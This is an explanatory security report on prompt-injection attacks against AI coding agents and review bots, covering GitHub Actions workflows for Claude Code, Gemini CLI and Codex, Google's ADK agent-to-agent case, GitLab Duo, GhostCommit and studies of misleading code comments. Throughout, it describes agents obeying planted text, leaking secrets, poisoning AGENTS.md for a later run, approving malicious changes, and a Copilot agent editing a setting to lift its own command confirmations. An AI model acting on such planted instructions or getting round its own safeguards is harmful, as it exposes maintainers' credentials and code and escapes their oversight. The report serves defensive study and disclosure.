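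The gap arises because workflows often deliver secrets through environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. A program normally passes a copy of these values to any program it starts, but it can remove some first. Claude Code's harness needs the Anthropic API key to call the model, so it keeps the key in its own copy. It starts the shell as a separate program with a copy that omits the key, and the sandbox stops the shell from looking into the harness. The file reader is part of the harness, so it runs outside the sandbox. Linux makes a program's environment variables readable as a file, so the file reader could open the harness's variables and return the key.

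Isolating the shell then did little to protect the key, because whatever the file reader returns goes into the prompt, and the model can include it in its next request to any other tool. Even the isolated shell could send out a key that it could not have found itself. Microsoft lists web requests, issue comments and the workflow's log among the other possible routes, depending on how the maintainer had set up the workflow.

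Microsoft obtained the Anthropic API key in a lab test with the shell's protections switched on. The planted text also got past the model's tendency to refuse such requests and GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials. A frontier AI model had found nothing in an hour of automated testing, and the researchers found the flaw only after they gave the model the action's code and directed its search. This may help explain why maintainers had not noticed the flaw.

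Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026. On 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, whose file reader refuses to open some sensitive system files. This closes the route Microsoft used, but it is a narrower fix than running the file reader inside the shell's sandbox. Microsoft points out that the key would not have been present there.

Guan's Copilot attack exposed a similar mistake. Both companies had removed secrets from the shell's environment but left them in other programs on the same runner. Anthropic's sandbox was stronger because it stopped the shell from inspecting those programs, but an attacker could get around this through a second tool. Keeping the valuable secret off the runner would protect it from every tool there, including any that a developer adds later.

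Microsoft recommends the "Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of outside text, access to secrets, and the power to act or communicate. It also recommends the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which separates untrusted text from the place where commands run. However, Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in a public repository led an agent on that system to reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories.

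### How far the vendors' warnings answer the researchers

CyberScoop asked OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub about Aikido's findings but printed no replies, so the fullest statement of the vendors' side is in their documentation. Before Aikido published its findings, the 20 November version of Anthropic's *Security* (2025) labelled the setting that admits everyone "RISKY". It called the setting a significant security risk and reserved it for workflows with very limited permissions.

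A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Security* describes removing secrets from the shell as a "best-effort" measure that reduces the risk of injection without eliminating it. It advises maintainers who open a workflow to strangers to use a GitHub token that expires with the job, because an attacker might recover a permanent one piece by piece over several runs. It also warns that full logs are public on public repositories.

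It is reasonable to argue that a maintainer who, despite these warnings, gives a labelling agent a powerful token and lets anyone trigger it bears a good part of the responsibility. Anthropic can't know what a particular project needs, whereas the maintainer decides who can start the workflow, which tools the model gets and what the token can do. The argument is strongest for Daelman's findings on Claude Code and Codex, where an outsider could get in only after someone had changed a default.

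Anthropic's November documentation says that, by default, bots could not start the action. In January 2026, RyotaK found that any bot of a type that anyone can create could start it in one of its two modes. Anthropic fixed this four days after his report.

Anthropic's own example of a triage workflow used the risky setting, with a note that triage required it if people without write access were to open issues. RyotaK says many repositories inherited the flaw from this example. He also disputes that the recommended use was safe, because permission to edit issues covers other people's issues and the job still has to hold an API key.

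The companies made similar mistakes in their own repositories. Daelman's main example was Google's triage workflow. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's workflow for labelling Codex issues was open to all users. Worty and Madder later built an attack on that workflow, described in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports further critical flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A warning in the documentation was unlikely to be enough for other users when the products' own developers had failed to configure them safely.

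Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* now warns that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends that a maintainer approve every outside contributor's workflow run. The advice is sound, but Guan says Anthropic added security notes to the documentation after his report, so earlier users probably did not have it. Anthropic had also chosen to give the model unrestricted tools, and a maintainer's approval of a pull request does not restrict them.

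The argument about operators' choices is weakest for Copilot and for Microsoft's finding. Copilot's user only had to assign an issue that looked harmless, and GitHub had designed the defences that failed. In Microsoft's test, the workflow was open to strangers, which Anthropic had warned against, but the protection that came with that choice did not cover the file reader. The June document says the protection applies to "subprocess environments". A specialist might infer that a tool inside the main program was exempt, but few maintainers would.

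The Next Web reports that none of the three vendors published an advisory or requested a CVE entry for Guan's findings, which left users of older versions unaware of the risk. Many projects rely on CVE entries to learn that a component needs updating. Anthropic did assign a CVE entry for the flaws presented at Black Hat in August.

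## Flaws in the workflows of the companies that make coding agents

Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop them. He chose these repositories because the vendors maintain them and so cannot blame a badly configured workflow on another maintainer. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged kept each company's default settings. Meged presented the results at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026.

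Meged found the same kind of mistake in all three. One part of the system labelled something safe, and a later part with more power relied on the label without checking what it covered. He builds AI agents for security testing, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but official records from Anthropic and Google confirm much of what he found.

### Claude Code: three fixes in about three months

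Claude Code's GitHub action has two modes. In one, the maintainer writes the prompt and chooses the tools. Meged studied the other, in which someone mentions Claude in an issue and Anthropic's defaults set what the model may do. Nobody is there to approve each step, so the defaults have to allow some tools in advance. According to an attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, these were file tools and a few shell commands for recording and uploading code changes.

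Anthropic knew that even a few shell commands were risky, so it added 23 checks for syntax that could insert a second command. Meged found a permitted command that contained no such syntax but still made the program receiving it start another one. The checks examined the command's text but did not account for how the program would interpret it. Any check on a command's text can fail in this way. An attacker who planted the command in an issue could steal the GitHub token, the Anthropic API key and every other secret in the workflow.

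Other projects were probably less exposed than Anthropic's own. Unless a project had turned off the default check for write access, a stranger would usually have needed someone there to start the agent.

Anthropic responded by removing most shell commands from this mode. Meged then compared two lists inside Claude Code. The first named more than 40 commands that the agent could run without asking, because they only read data. The second, shorter list named the commands that the harness confined to the project's folder. A command on the first list but not the second could read any file on the runner.

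Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, meaning the attacks it sets out to stop, and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It said it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then reported one, in which the agent read the workflow's secrets and a reporting option copied them into the run's summary. Anthropic blocked the leak through the summary but did not change how the agent reads files.

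The third finding was another way to send data out. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally needed permission to visit a site, but not for about 98 approved sites, such as documentation pages and package registries. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models, including pages an attacker might control. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts requests for some files as downloads, so the requests could carry data to whoever had published the files.

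Anthropic's second reply looks like a mistake in hindsight. On a runner where secrets are readable as files, little besides the folder restriction kept the model from reading them, though it may well be true that nobody designed it as a barrier. Blocking one way to get the secrets out left Meged free to look for another.

### Gemini CLI: a restriction that did not restrict

At Google, Meged targeted the issue triage workflow in the Gemini CLI repository. Daelman had already shown that the few commands the workflow allowed were enough to leak credentials. Meged found that the allowlist did not restrict the model to those commands.

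The action ran in a mode that automatically approves every tool call. When the harness registered the shell tool at the start, it checked the allowlist only to confirm that an entry was not empty and that a path existed. It did not check the model's later shell commands against the list.

Google had also removed secrets from the program that ran the model's commands, but a command could still read them from another program on the runner, as in Guan's attack on Copilot. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a stranger could use one issue to obtain the workflow's secrets and write access to a repository with more than 100,000 GitHub stars.

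Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, which GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, covers the allowlist and a second flaw. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* describes how, in unattended runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If a workflow fetches a stranger's proposed change, the stranger can supply those settings. Novee's report, which The Hacker News quotes, explains that malicious settings could run a command on the host before the agent's sandbox started. Because the harness acted on the settings file, even a model that never obeyed planted text would not have prevented this.

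Google changed how unattended runs decide which folders to trust and warned that the update could break existing workflows. This fix was more thorough than blocking one way out at a time, but some users had to change their set-up.

### Why the severity scores disagree

The table compares the two CVE entries. The Claude Code entry comes from MITRE, and the Gemini CLI entry comes from MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The US National Vulnerability Database rates flaws separately from the vendors. Its ratings here come from two sites that republish its data, sec-certs' *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). CVSS, the standard scoring system, runs from 0 to 10.

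| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Flaw described | Pre-approved website through which data could leave | Settings file that could run a command before the sandbox started |
| Affected versions | From 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 | Before 0.39.1; GitHub action before 0.1.22 |
| First fixed version | 2.1.163 | 0.39.1; GitHub action 0.1.22 |
| Vendor's score (CVSS 4) | 6.0, medium | 10.0, critical |
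| US database's rating | Critical | 7.8, high (CVSS 3) |
| Could attackers automate it? (CISA) | No | Yes |
| Exploitation known in June 2026 (CISA) | None | None |

Anthropic scored the flaw 6.0 because it judged that an attacker first needs a way to get text into the model's context, and that a user has to take part, if only by running Claude Code as usual. It also judged that the attacker could read data but not change or disrupt anything.

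Without the first two judgements, the same flaw would score 8.7, still below the 9.0 threshold for "critical". The database probably rejected the third judgement as well. It mostly uses version 3 of CVSS, in which a flaw that only exposes data cannot score above 8.6, so a critical rating would mean the database also counted some ability to tamper or disrupt. This is an inference from the scoring rules, because sec-certs lists the rating without its components.

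Anthropic's view is reasonable for a developer who runs the agent personally and has to point it at hostile material before an attack can happen. It fits a pipeline less well, because a stranger's issue may start the run with no user involved, and the leaked data may be a token that can change the repository. Version 4 of CVSS has three separate fields for harm to other systems. Google set all three to high for its flaw, while Anthropic set them to none.

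The ratings for Gemini CLI disagree in the opposite direction. Under version 3, a flaw with severe effects that an attacker must exploit from the machine itself typically scores 7.8, and a scorer might well put a malicious file in a folder in that category. In a pipeline, though, the file arrives over the internet in a pull request. The higher rating is probably the better guide for anyone who runs either product in a pipeline.

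Both CVE entries also leave out part of what Meged reported. Anthropic's entry covers only the approved website, not the command checker or the mismatched lists. The description in Google's entry covers the settings file but not the allowlist, although both appear in the title of Google's advisory. A maintainer who read only these entries would not learn that a command checker and a tool restriction had failed.

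### Codex: instructions left for the next run

OpenAI's workflow for spotting duplicate issues used Codex twice. The first run read and classified an issue written by a stranger, so OpenAI gave this run no tools and strict instructions. An ordinary program then checked the classification, and a second run, which had a GitHub token, applied the label.

Both runs worked in the same folder, which undermined a careful design close to what many security guides recommend. Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md from its working folder at the start of each run and treats the contents as the project's instructions. The first run could write to that file even though it was supposed to have no tools. The check between the runs passed because the classification was fine, and the second run then followed a stranger's instructions with access to the token.

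According to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026), an outsider could run code on Anthropic's and Google's runners, but at OpenAI could only take over the agent's next run. How bad that is depends on what that run's token permits.

OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. It also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, according to eSecurity Planet. These steps address a flaw in the workflow more than a defect in Codex, and there is a case for that approach. A coding agent has to be able to write files in its workspace, and users want it to load project instructions from a file. Both behaviours work as designed, and the problem arose because a trusted agent ran in a folder that an untrusted one had just used.

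Meged answers that Codex already made an exception for files of this kind. Its sandbox stopped the agent from writing the scripts that run automatically when a developer commits a change, because an attacker could plant one and wait for someone with more authority to trigger it. AGENTS.md carries the same risk, except that another agent triggers it. The researchers also warned that other organisations with multi-pass workflows might still be vulnerable. They seem to have the stronger argument on this point, since OpenAI's own engineers had separated the two runs with some care and still missed the shared file.

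In November 2026, Worty and Madder, of the security company Depi, reported a chain of flaws in OpenAI's pipeline leading from a GitHub issue to control over publishing the official Codex package. OpenAI replaced the agent at the start of the chain with a model call that cannot run commands. Antipov (2026) points out in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that Depi did not prove the whole chain against OpenAI's actual settings, and that nothing suggests anyone tampered with the package.

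### What users lose without an advisory

Witts writes that the vendors patched all of the flaws, but for Codex this is true mainly of OpenAI's own repository. Fixing OpenAI's workflow file does not protect other projects that built similar workflows, and OpenAI issued no advisory that would have alerted their maintainers to check them.

An advisory gives a flaw an identifier, a list of affected versions and a severity. Security scanners compare the identifiers and versions with the software a company has installed and raise an alert when they match. Without an entry, there is no alert, and the maintainer has to come across a conference talk or a change in the documentation to learn of the flaw. The lack of an advisory also makes the extent of the Codex repair hard to establish. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)* includes AGENTS.md among the files that OpenAI now write-protects, whereas eSecurity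 Planet mentions only the new documentation and the changes to the repository. Other users get the protection by updating if it is part of Codex, but not if it is part of OpenAI's own workflow.

To be fair to OpenAI, the CVE system doesn't suit this sort of problem well. A workflow is a file that people copy and adapt, with no version number for a scanner to match. An advisory would have to describe the dangerous combination of features in words, and readers would have to check their own workflows by hand.

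That excuse does not cover fixes to the Codex program itself, which does have version numbers. *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt* (Rapoport, 2026) reviews seven weeks of stable releases and identifies security fixes that OpenAI explained in the linked code changes but did not announce in any advisory, bulletin or CVE entry. Users who stayed on an older version were not warned that it lacked these fixes. The public explanations are useful to researchers, and presumably also to attackers.

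The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors, told OpenAI about a Codex vulnerability in February 2026. OpenAI replied that the flaw was not in the default product. Zero Day Initiative (2026) published its own advisory in April, and the only mitigation it could offer was to restrict use of the product.

Delays cause a similar problem. Google's advisory appeared on 24 April, but MITRE did not publish the CVE entry until 24 June, so the flaw with the highest severity score in this group had no CVE number for two months. Anthropic's fix probably reached users sooner, since the security company Wiz notes that copies of Claude Code on standard automatic updates will have received it. Pipelines that stay on a fixed version, which is otherwise good practice, would not have received the fix.

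### One agent starting another at Google

Two days before Meged's talk, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security published an account of a related failure in another Google repository, the one for the Agent Development Kit for Python, which programmers use to build agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a public agent that read incoming pull requests and could label them or comment on them. A more powerful agent reviewed code and carried out other requests, but only when a project member or another trusted user asked it to in a comment.

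Google had given the public agent an ordinary user account with collaborator status, one of the trusted groups. If planted text got the public agent to post a suitably worded comment, the powerful agent would accept it as a collaborator's request. The workflow checked which account a comment came from, but this check was unreliable because a stranger could control what the public agent's account posted.

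Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent attacking another in production. The weakness was in a production repository, but he ran the complete attack in a laboratory copy, where his first attempts had no effect on the model. Another researcher had already got the public agent on the production repository to post a harmless test phrase, which makes the first half of the attack credible there too.

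The maintainers had meant to limit the powerful agent to certain GitHub tools, but a missing setting also gave it access to the shell, and through the shell to the job's token. An attacker with the token could edit other people's comments and submit reviews under the name of GitHub's automation, but could not change code. That access was enough to fake the record of a review and persuade a maintainer to merge a malicious change.

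Google declined to pay for the report because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, and its programme does not reward attacks that depend on deceiving someone. It credited Lisichkin and hardened the repository. The decision follows Google's rules, but Google perhaps underrates how much a busy maintainer relies on a review that appears to have happened.

Within days of the first discovery, Google's developers had added two more agents to the repository, with the same weakness and more valuable credentials to steal. One analysed issues from outsiders, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted user asked for them. As before, the first agent could post that request itself. The second held a Google Cloud key and a long-lived token for the collaborator account. Its only safeguard was a check on the text of shell commands, which Lisichkin bypassed, and nothing checked the files it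 wrote. He showed on video that the token could be stolen, but he could not tell whether it allowed changes to the main code or what the cloud key gave access to, so a poisoned release is possible but has not been demonstrated.

Google later deleted the vulnerable workflows, according to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). The case became public in August, but PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* dates the fix to July, about a month after Lisichkin's first report. Lisichkin says the flaws did not compromise the repository in the meantime because Google's existing rules protected the main code and required a human review before any merge.

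## Hidden text that changes code suggestions and reviews

In Google's repository, the last barrier was a rule that a person must review every change before it enters the main code. Many AI tools depend on a similar arrangement, in which the model runs nothing itself. It proposes code, answers a question about a change or recommends merging it, and a person or another program decides what to do with the output. An attacker who influences the output does harm only if that person or program acts on it, for example when a developer pastes in the suggested code or a repository merges a change because a model approved it.

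### What the model reads and people may not see

Programmers write comments in source code to explain it to each other. The compiler skips comments when it turns source code into a form the machine can run, so they don't affect what the software does. A model reads them along with the code, and it often needs to, since a comment may be the only record of why a check is missing or which other part of the system performs it. The title and description of a pull request are also useful, because it is hard to judge a change without knowing its purpose.

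On a public repository, a stranger can write much of this text and hide some of it from people. GitHub and GitLab let users format text in Markdown, a simple markup language, but the formatted version they display can leave out parts of the original. Guan's attack on Copilot exploited this difference. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, most agents receive the raw Markdown, so a model can receive text that a maintainer viewing the same pull request doesn't see.

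Some planted comments contain instructions for the model, such as to recommend a certain package or leave a flaw out of its report. This is indirect prompt injection. Other comments contain no instructions but misdescribe the code, for example by saying that another part of the program has already checked the input, so that the model draws the wrong conclusion. Most defences against injection try to stop a model from treating data as instructions. They do little about a false description, which the model correctly treats as data. A reviewer cannot simply ignore such descriptions either, because most comments in an ordinary project are written in good faith.

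### GitLab Duo

Duo is an assistant built into GitLab that runs on Anthropic's Claude. It suggests code, answers questions and reviews merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. In May 2025, Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* described how Duo followed instructions that researchers had hidden in a project's source code, commit messages, and the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests. Instructions in all of these places worked because Duo analysed everything on the page to give a useful answer. Some of the planted text was invisible on GitLab's website.

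The victim only had to ask Duo a normal question about the material. Duo could then include a malicious JavaScript package in the code it recommended, present a dangerous link as safe, or describe a malicious merge request to a reviewer as harmless. The package attack resembles slopsquatting, except that the attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to invent a package name. Legit Security doesn't give success rates, so it isn't clear how reliably these attacks worked.

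A separate flaw allowed data to leak even if the user did not act on Duo's answer. GitLab's page displayed Duo's replies line by line and turned each piece into HTML, the language of web pages, before the structure of the whole reply was known. Some text that should only have been displayed could therefore become a working part of the page. GitLab passed the replies through a standard filter that removes scripts but allows images by default. A browser automatically requests an image from whatever address the page gives, and the request can carry data to the owner of that address.

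Duo also had the same access as the person using it. Instructions planted in a public project could make it fetch code from a private project that the victim was allowed to see, and the victim's browser would send that code out when it tried to load an image. Legit demonstrated this with a private merge request. The same method could have exposed confidential issues, where companies often discuss security flaws they haven't fixed yet. In OWASP's terms, this was improper output handling, but the unsafe output went to a browser instead of a shell.

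Legit reported the problems on 12 February 2025. GitLab's patch stops Duo from rendering images, forms and similar elements that point outside gitlab.com. This is a sound fix for the leak because it works regardless of what the model writes. It doesn't prevent bad package recommendations or false assurances, because these don't need HTML.

Legit writes that GitLab also acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed both problems. But the only change Legit describes is the one to rendering, and a complete fix for the injection would be surprising if David C is right about how models work. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* concludes that GitLab fixed the rendering bug "but the risk remains", which seems the safer reading. Techzine's argument that the flaw had little to do with AI is fair for the rendering bug, which any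 chat window could have, but not for the injection, since an ordinary program would not follow instructions in a stranger's comment to recommend a package.

### GhostCommit

GhostCommit is a demonstration attack that carries its instructions in an image. The ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it in July 2026. The group first tried a pull request that openly told a coding agent to leak a project's secrets. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images*, the AI review tools CodeRabbit and Cursor's Bugbot caught it immediately and rated it high severity. The researchers then moved the instructions into an image and referred to it in AGENTS.md, the project instruction file that also featured in Meged's work on Codex.

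The attack starts only after a maintainer has merged this pull request, when a developer asks a coding agent for an unrelated feature. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. As Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) explains, the agent copies the contents of the project's .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys, into the new code, disguised as an ordinary constant. The developer gets the feature and may well approve the code. If the repository is public, the attacker can then collect the keys from it.

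The two review tools missed the image version. CodeRabbit's default settings exclude image files from review, and Bugbot returned no findings, according to Infortech's *Hackers are now hiding attack instructions inside images* (2026). The researchers had written "malicious prompt injection" in the image, where anyone who opened it would have seen the warning. The weakness was that the coding agent would later read a file that the review tools had never examined.

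Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet followed the hidden instructions in the code editors Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Claude Code, which refused with every model tested. Since the same model behaved differently, the harness must account for much of the difference, perhaps through its standing instructions or the way it presents project files. However, Hyrax gives only ten runs per agent, and an agent that refused all ten could still comply in up to about a quarter of cases.

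### Do comments change a model reviewer's verdict?

GhostCommit worked because the reviewers did not read the attacker's text. Three studies from 2026 tested model reviewers that did read such text, and their main results seem to contradict each other.

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found no reliable effect when it tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 short programs written for the study, each with one known flaw. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit on changes that undid developers' fixes for 33 vulnerabilities in real projects, submitting the changes in isolated copies of those projects. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested four specialised flaw detectors on code with a common memory error, in which a program uses a reference that may point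 to nothing.

| Study | Sample | Effect of fixed text | Effect of text tailored to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | 100 synthetic programs, 8 models | Miss rates changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, none of it statistically significant | Not tested |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 33 past vulnerabilities, 20 projects, 2 review tools | One additional approval in 264 tests, which five repeat reviews all reversed | 32 of 33 changes approved, compared with 4 under a neutral description |
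| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | 125 flawed C and C++ functions, 4 detectors | 3% to 17% of correct verdicts reversed | 91% to 100% of correct verdicts reversed |

The studies' results agree much better when fixed and tailored text are considered separately. A stock comment vouching for the code rarely works and sometimes backfires. In one test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code wrote that security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments. A specific, plausible argument for the particular change is far more effective, especially if the attacker can revise it after each rejection. Even the first tailored version got 15 of the 33 changes approved.

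Thornton's null result is useful but narrower than the title suggests. Thornton explicitly excluded attackers who adapt. The comments changed individual verdicts in both directions. When they were added, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed four flaws it had found in the uncommented code and found four it had missed. With 100 programs, the test would very probably have detected a ten-point change in a commercial model. The open models' verdicts varied more, so the test could have missed a change of nearly that size. The main set of comments also mixed false claims about earlier security reviews with orders not to report the flaw, so the test can't separate their effects.

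The other two studies are mostly about misleading descriptions of code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's comments made false claims about safety that the detector could not verify from the code it was given. Alexopoulos and colleagues' attack changes how the reviewer interprets the code, which they distinguish from hijacking a model's instructions. A reviewer that ignored every planted order could therefore still approve a dangerous change for what looked like good reasons.

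The highest figures may not apply to every reviewer. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors ran on small or older models, such as GPT-4o, and the attacker could read each detector's explanation before trying again. Alexopoulos and colleagues used newer Claude models, but the attacker could test each change privately on the same review tool, at an average cost of less than two dollars per attempt. Such testing is realistic against many open-source projects, whose review settings are public, but less so against a company that keeps its settings private.

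In a separate experiment, the same team gave six models 497 files, about half of them vulnerable and half already fixed, under five different prompts. When the prompt included a claim that the code was free of a particular type of flaw, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, which was not statistically significant. But under the neutral prompt GPT-4o-mini had also flagged 96.8% of the fixed files, so its high starting rate came mainly from flagging nearly every file. Opus 4.5 identified the actual vulnerability in only 54% of the cases counted as its detections. The claim of safety was also in the request itself, which an outside attacker normally doesn't control.

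Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that fixed, misleading comments in malicious code reduced detection to 53% under the worst conditions. File size had a larger effect, and models detected only 12% to 18% of malicious code in very large files, whatever the comments said. Losing track of the code may therefore be a bigger problem for AI reviewers than believing false comments.

### Removing the text or warning the model

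The simplest defence is to tell the model not to trust comments. In Thornton's tests, models missed 14 flaws only after comments were added, and this instruction reduced that number to 4. A similar warning did much less against tailored text, with which Wu and Nita-Rotaru still reversed more than 90% of correct verdicts on three of their four detectors. Some detectors described the comment as untrusted and later repeated its claim as fact.

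Removing the text works better. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the description from each approved change and, where that wasn't enough, the comments and commit message too. The reviewers then caught every change they had rejected under the neutral description. But honest comments are useful, and when Thornton removed them all, DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried a compromise in which a second model removed only the claims it could not confirm from the visible code. This cut successful attacks to below 3%. But they tested it on comments the attacker had already written, so an attacker who could adapt to the filter might do better.

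Another option is to use static analysis tools, which search code for known patterns of error without running it and never interpret comments. Thornton gave the tools' findings to the models to verify, and the models found 96.9% of the flaws, the best result of any defence in the study. The figure is probably optimistic, because Thornton built the sample from flaws that such tools could detect.

### What a human reviewer can catch

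A reviewer can catch a manipulated suggestion without finding the hidden instruction, because an unfamiliar package, an unexplained constant or a missing security check is visible in the code. Human review therefore defends against Duo's altered suggestions and the last stage of GhostCommit, provided the reviewer reads the code closely and knows what should be there.

Checking the model's output is a weaker defence when that output is a verdict on code. If Duo wrongly tells a developer that a merge request is safe, nothing in the answer looks suspicious. To catch the error, the developer would have to review the merge request independently, which is the work Duo was supposed to save.

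There is little direct evidence on how people handle planted text. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test human reviewers, though they expect their artificial pull requests would have raised suspicion. They also cite two cases with human reviewers. A trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, hid a backdoor in what looked like routine maintenance, and researchers at the University of Minnesota got deliberately flawed changes partway through review for the Linux kernel. Thornton cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. None of this evidence measures how well people resist hidden instructions, but it gives little reason to assume that a person will catch what the model missed.

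According to Hyrax, the ASSET group examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 active repositories and found that 73% were merged without meaningful scrutiny from a person or a bot. Many of these may have been maintainers' own changes, so the figure doesn't show how easily a stranger could get a change merged. It does suggest that a repository can require approval for changes without anyone reading them closely.

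Automatic merging removes even that chance. If a repository merges whatever the model approves, the merging software executes the model's approval as a command, like any other interpreter. The attacker then needs only one favourable review. Alexopoulos and colleagues had each approved change reviewed five more times. Claude Code approved the changes again in 76% of these repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%, so requiring several approvals would help somewhat but would not stop most of these changes.

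The team suggests that projects could stop using model security reviews on pull requests from untrusted contributors, because an approval may create false confidence. That seems too strong, since the same tools rejected 29 of the 33 dangerous changes when the description was neutral, and so would catch many careless attackers. Projects would do better to take seriously any problems a model flags, but not treat its approval as evidence that a change is safe.

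Adding a second model doesn't necessarily provide an independent opinion. One of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors had several agents debate each suspected flaw, one of which was assigned to defend the code. Tailored comments reversed all 105 of its correct verdicts, partly because the defender could cite the false comment as evidence. The researchers then had a model separately analyse the code without its comments and passed the findings to each detector. This stopped every attack on one detector, but the debating agents still changed 96% of their correct verdicts because they could overrule the separate analysis after reading the comments.

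## Commands run on developers' own machines

A coding agent on a developer's own computer usually runs with that developer's permissions. It can read the same files, use the same keys and act through any account still logged in, which may include GitHub, a cloud provider and a package registry. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, studied machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, a supply chain attack in late 2025, and found more than ten secrets on 44% of them. SC Media reported a total of 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian checked.

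The harness can also ask for the developer's approval before it runs a command, but that only helps if nobody else can turn off the approval requirement.

### A Copilot agent that could approve its own commands

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode required developers to confirm shell commands, but it wrote edits to files in the project folder straight to disk without confirmation. One of those files could hold a setting that turned off all confirmations, so planted text could get the agent to change the setting and then run any shell command. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* (2025) demonstrated this on Windows, macOS and Linux. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations of VS Code included it.

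The instructions could come from a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. Instructions written in invisible text also worked, but less reliably, because models often refused them and VS Code warns about invisible characters.

Copilot's design treated editing a text file as safe and running a command as risky. This is reasonable for most files, but not for one that controls which actions the harness may take without asking the user. The AGENTS.md flaw in OpenAI's workflow was similar, but exploiting it required two runs of the agent. The Copilot attack required only one because the new setting took effect immediately.

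Embrace The Red reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, said some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. At least one other researcher had reported it independently. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 until 17.14.12 as affected.

Embrace The Red explains why protecting one setting would not have been enough, though it doesn't describe how the fix works. The agent could also write to other project files that start programs or connect it to new tools, and to the configuration files of any other coding agent in the same folder. According to the blog, it would be better for a person to approve every edit before it reaches the disk. That would close all of these routes, but someone would have to approve a great many edits.

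Microsoft rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10, knew of no exploitation and thought it unlikely, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). The score is for a local attack, as was the US database's score for Gemini CLI. In November Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, which let an attacker bypass a security feature. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives the cause as "improper validation of generative AI output", so this time the official description attributed the flaw to the software that handled the model's answer.

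A project's settings can be dangerous even if no agent edits them. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Once a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically.

### A prompt inside the Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q had already been the target of a real attack. In July 2025 an intruder added a prompt to its VS Code extension, and Amazon distributed the modified extension to users as version 1.84.0. Because the prompt came with the extension, nobody had to open a hostile project or read a hostile web page.

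The intruder got in through CodeBuild, the build service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. CodeBuild can automatically build the code in a pull request, which means running a stranger's code. It also kept the repository's access token in the memory of the same build environment. AWS (2025) says the intruder used this method to extract the tokens for two of its open-source repositories, one of which contained the Amazon Q extension.

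That token should have had fewer permissions. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token allowed the intruder to commit code to the repository, and the release process then included that code automatically. No model had misbehaved up to this point. As at Cline, a job that outsiders could influence had access to a credential that could change what users installed.

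The added code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent on the user's machine and give it the prompt. Nudge Security says the injected commands threatened the user's files and cloud resources and could have caused serious disruption, so their purpose seems to have been damage rather than theft.

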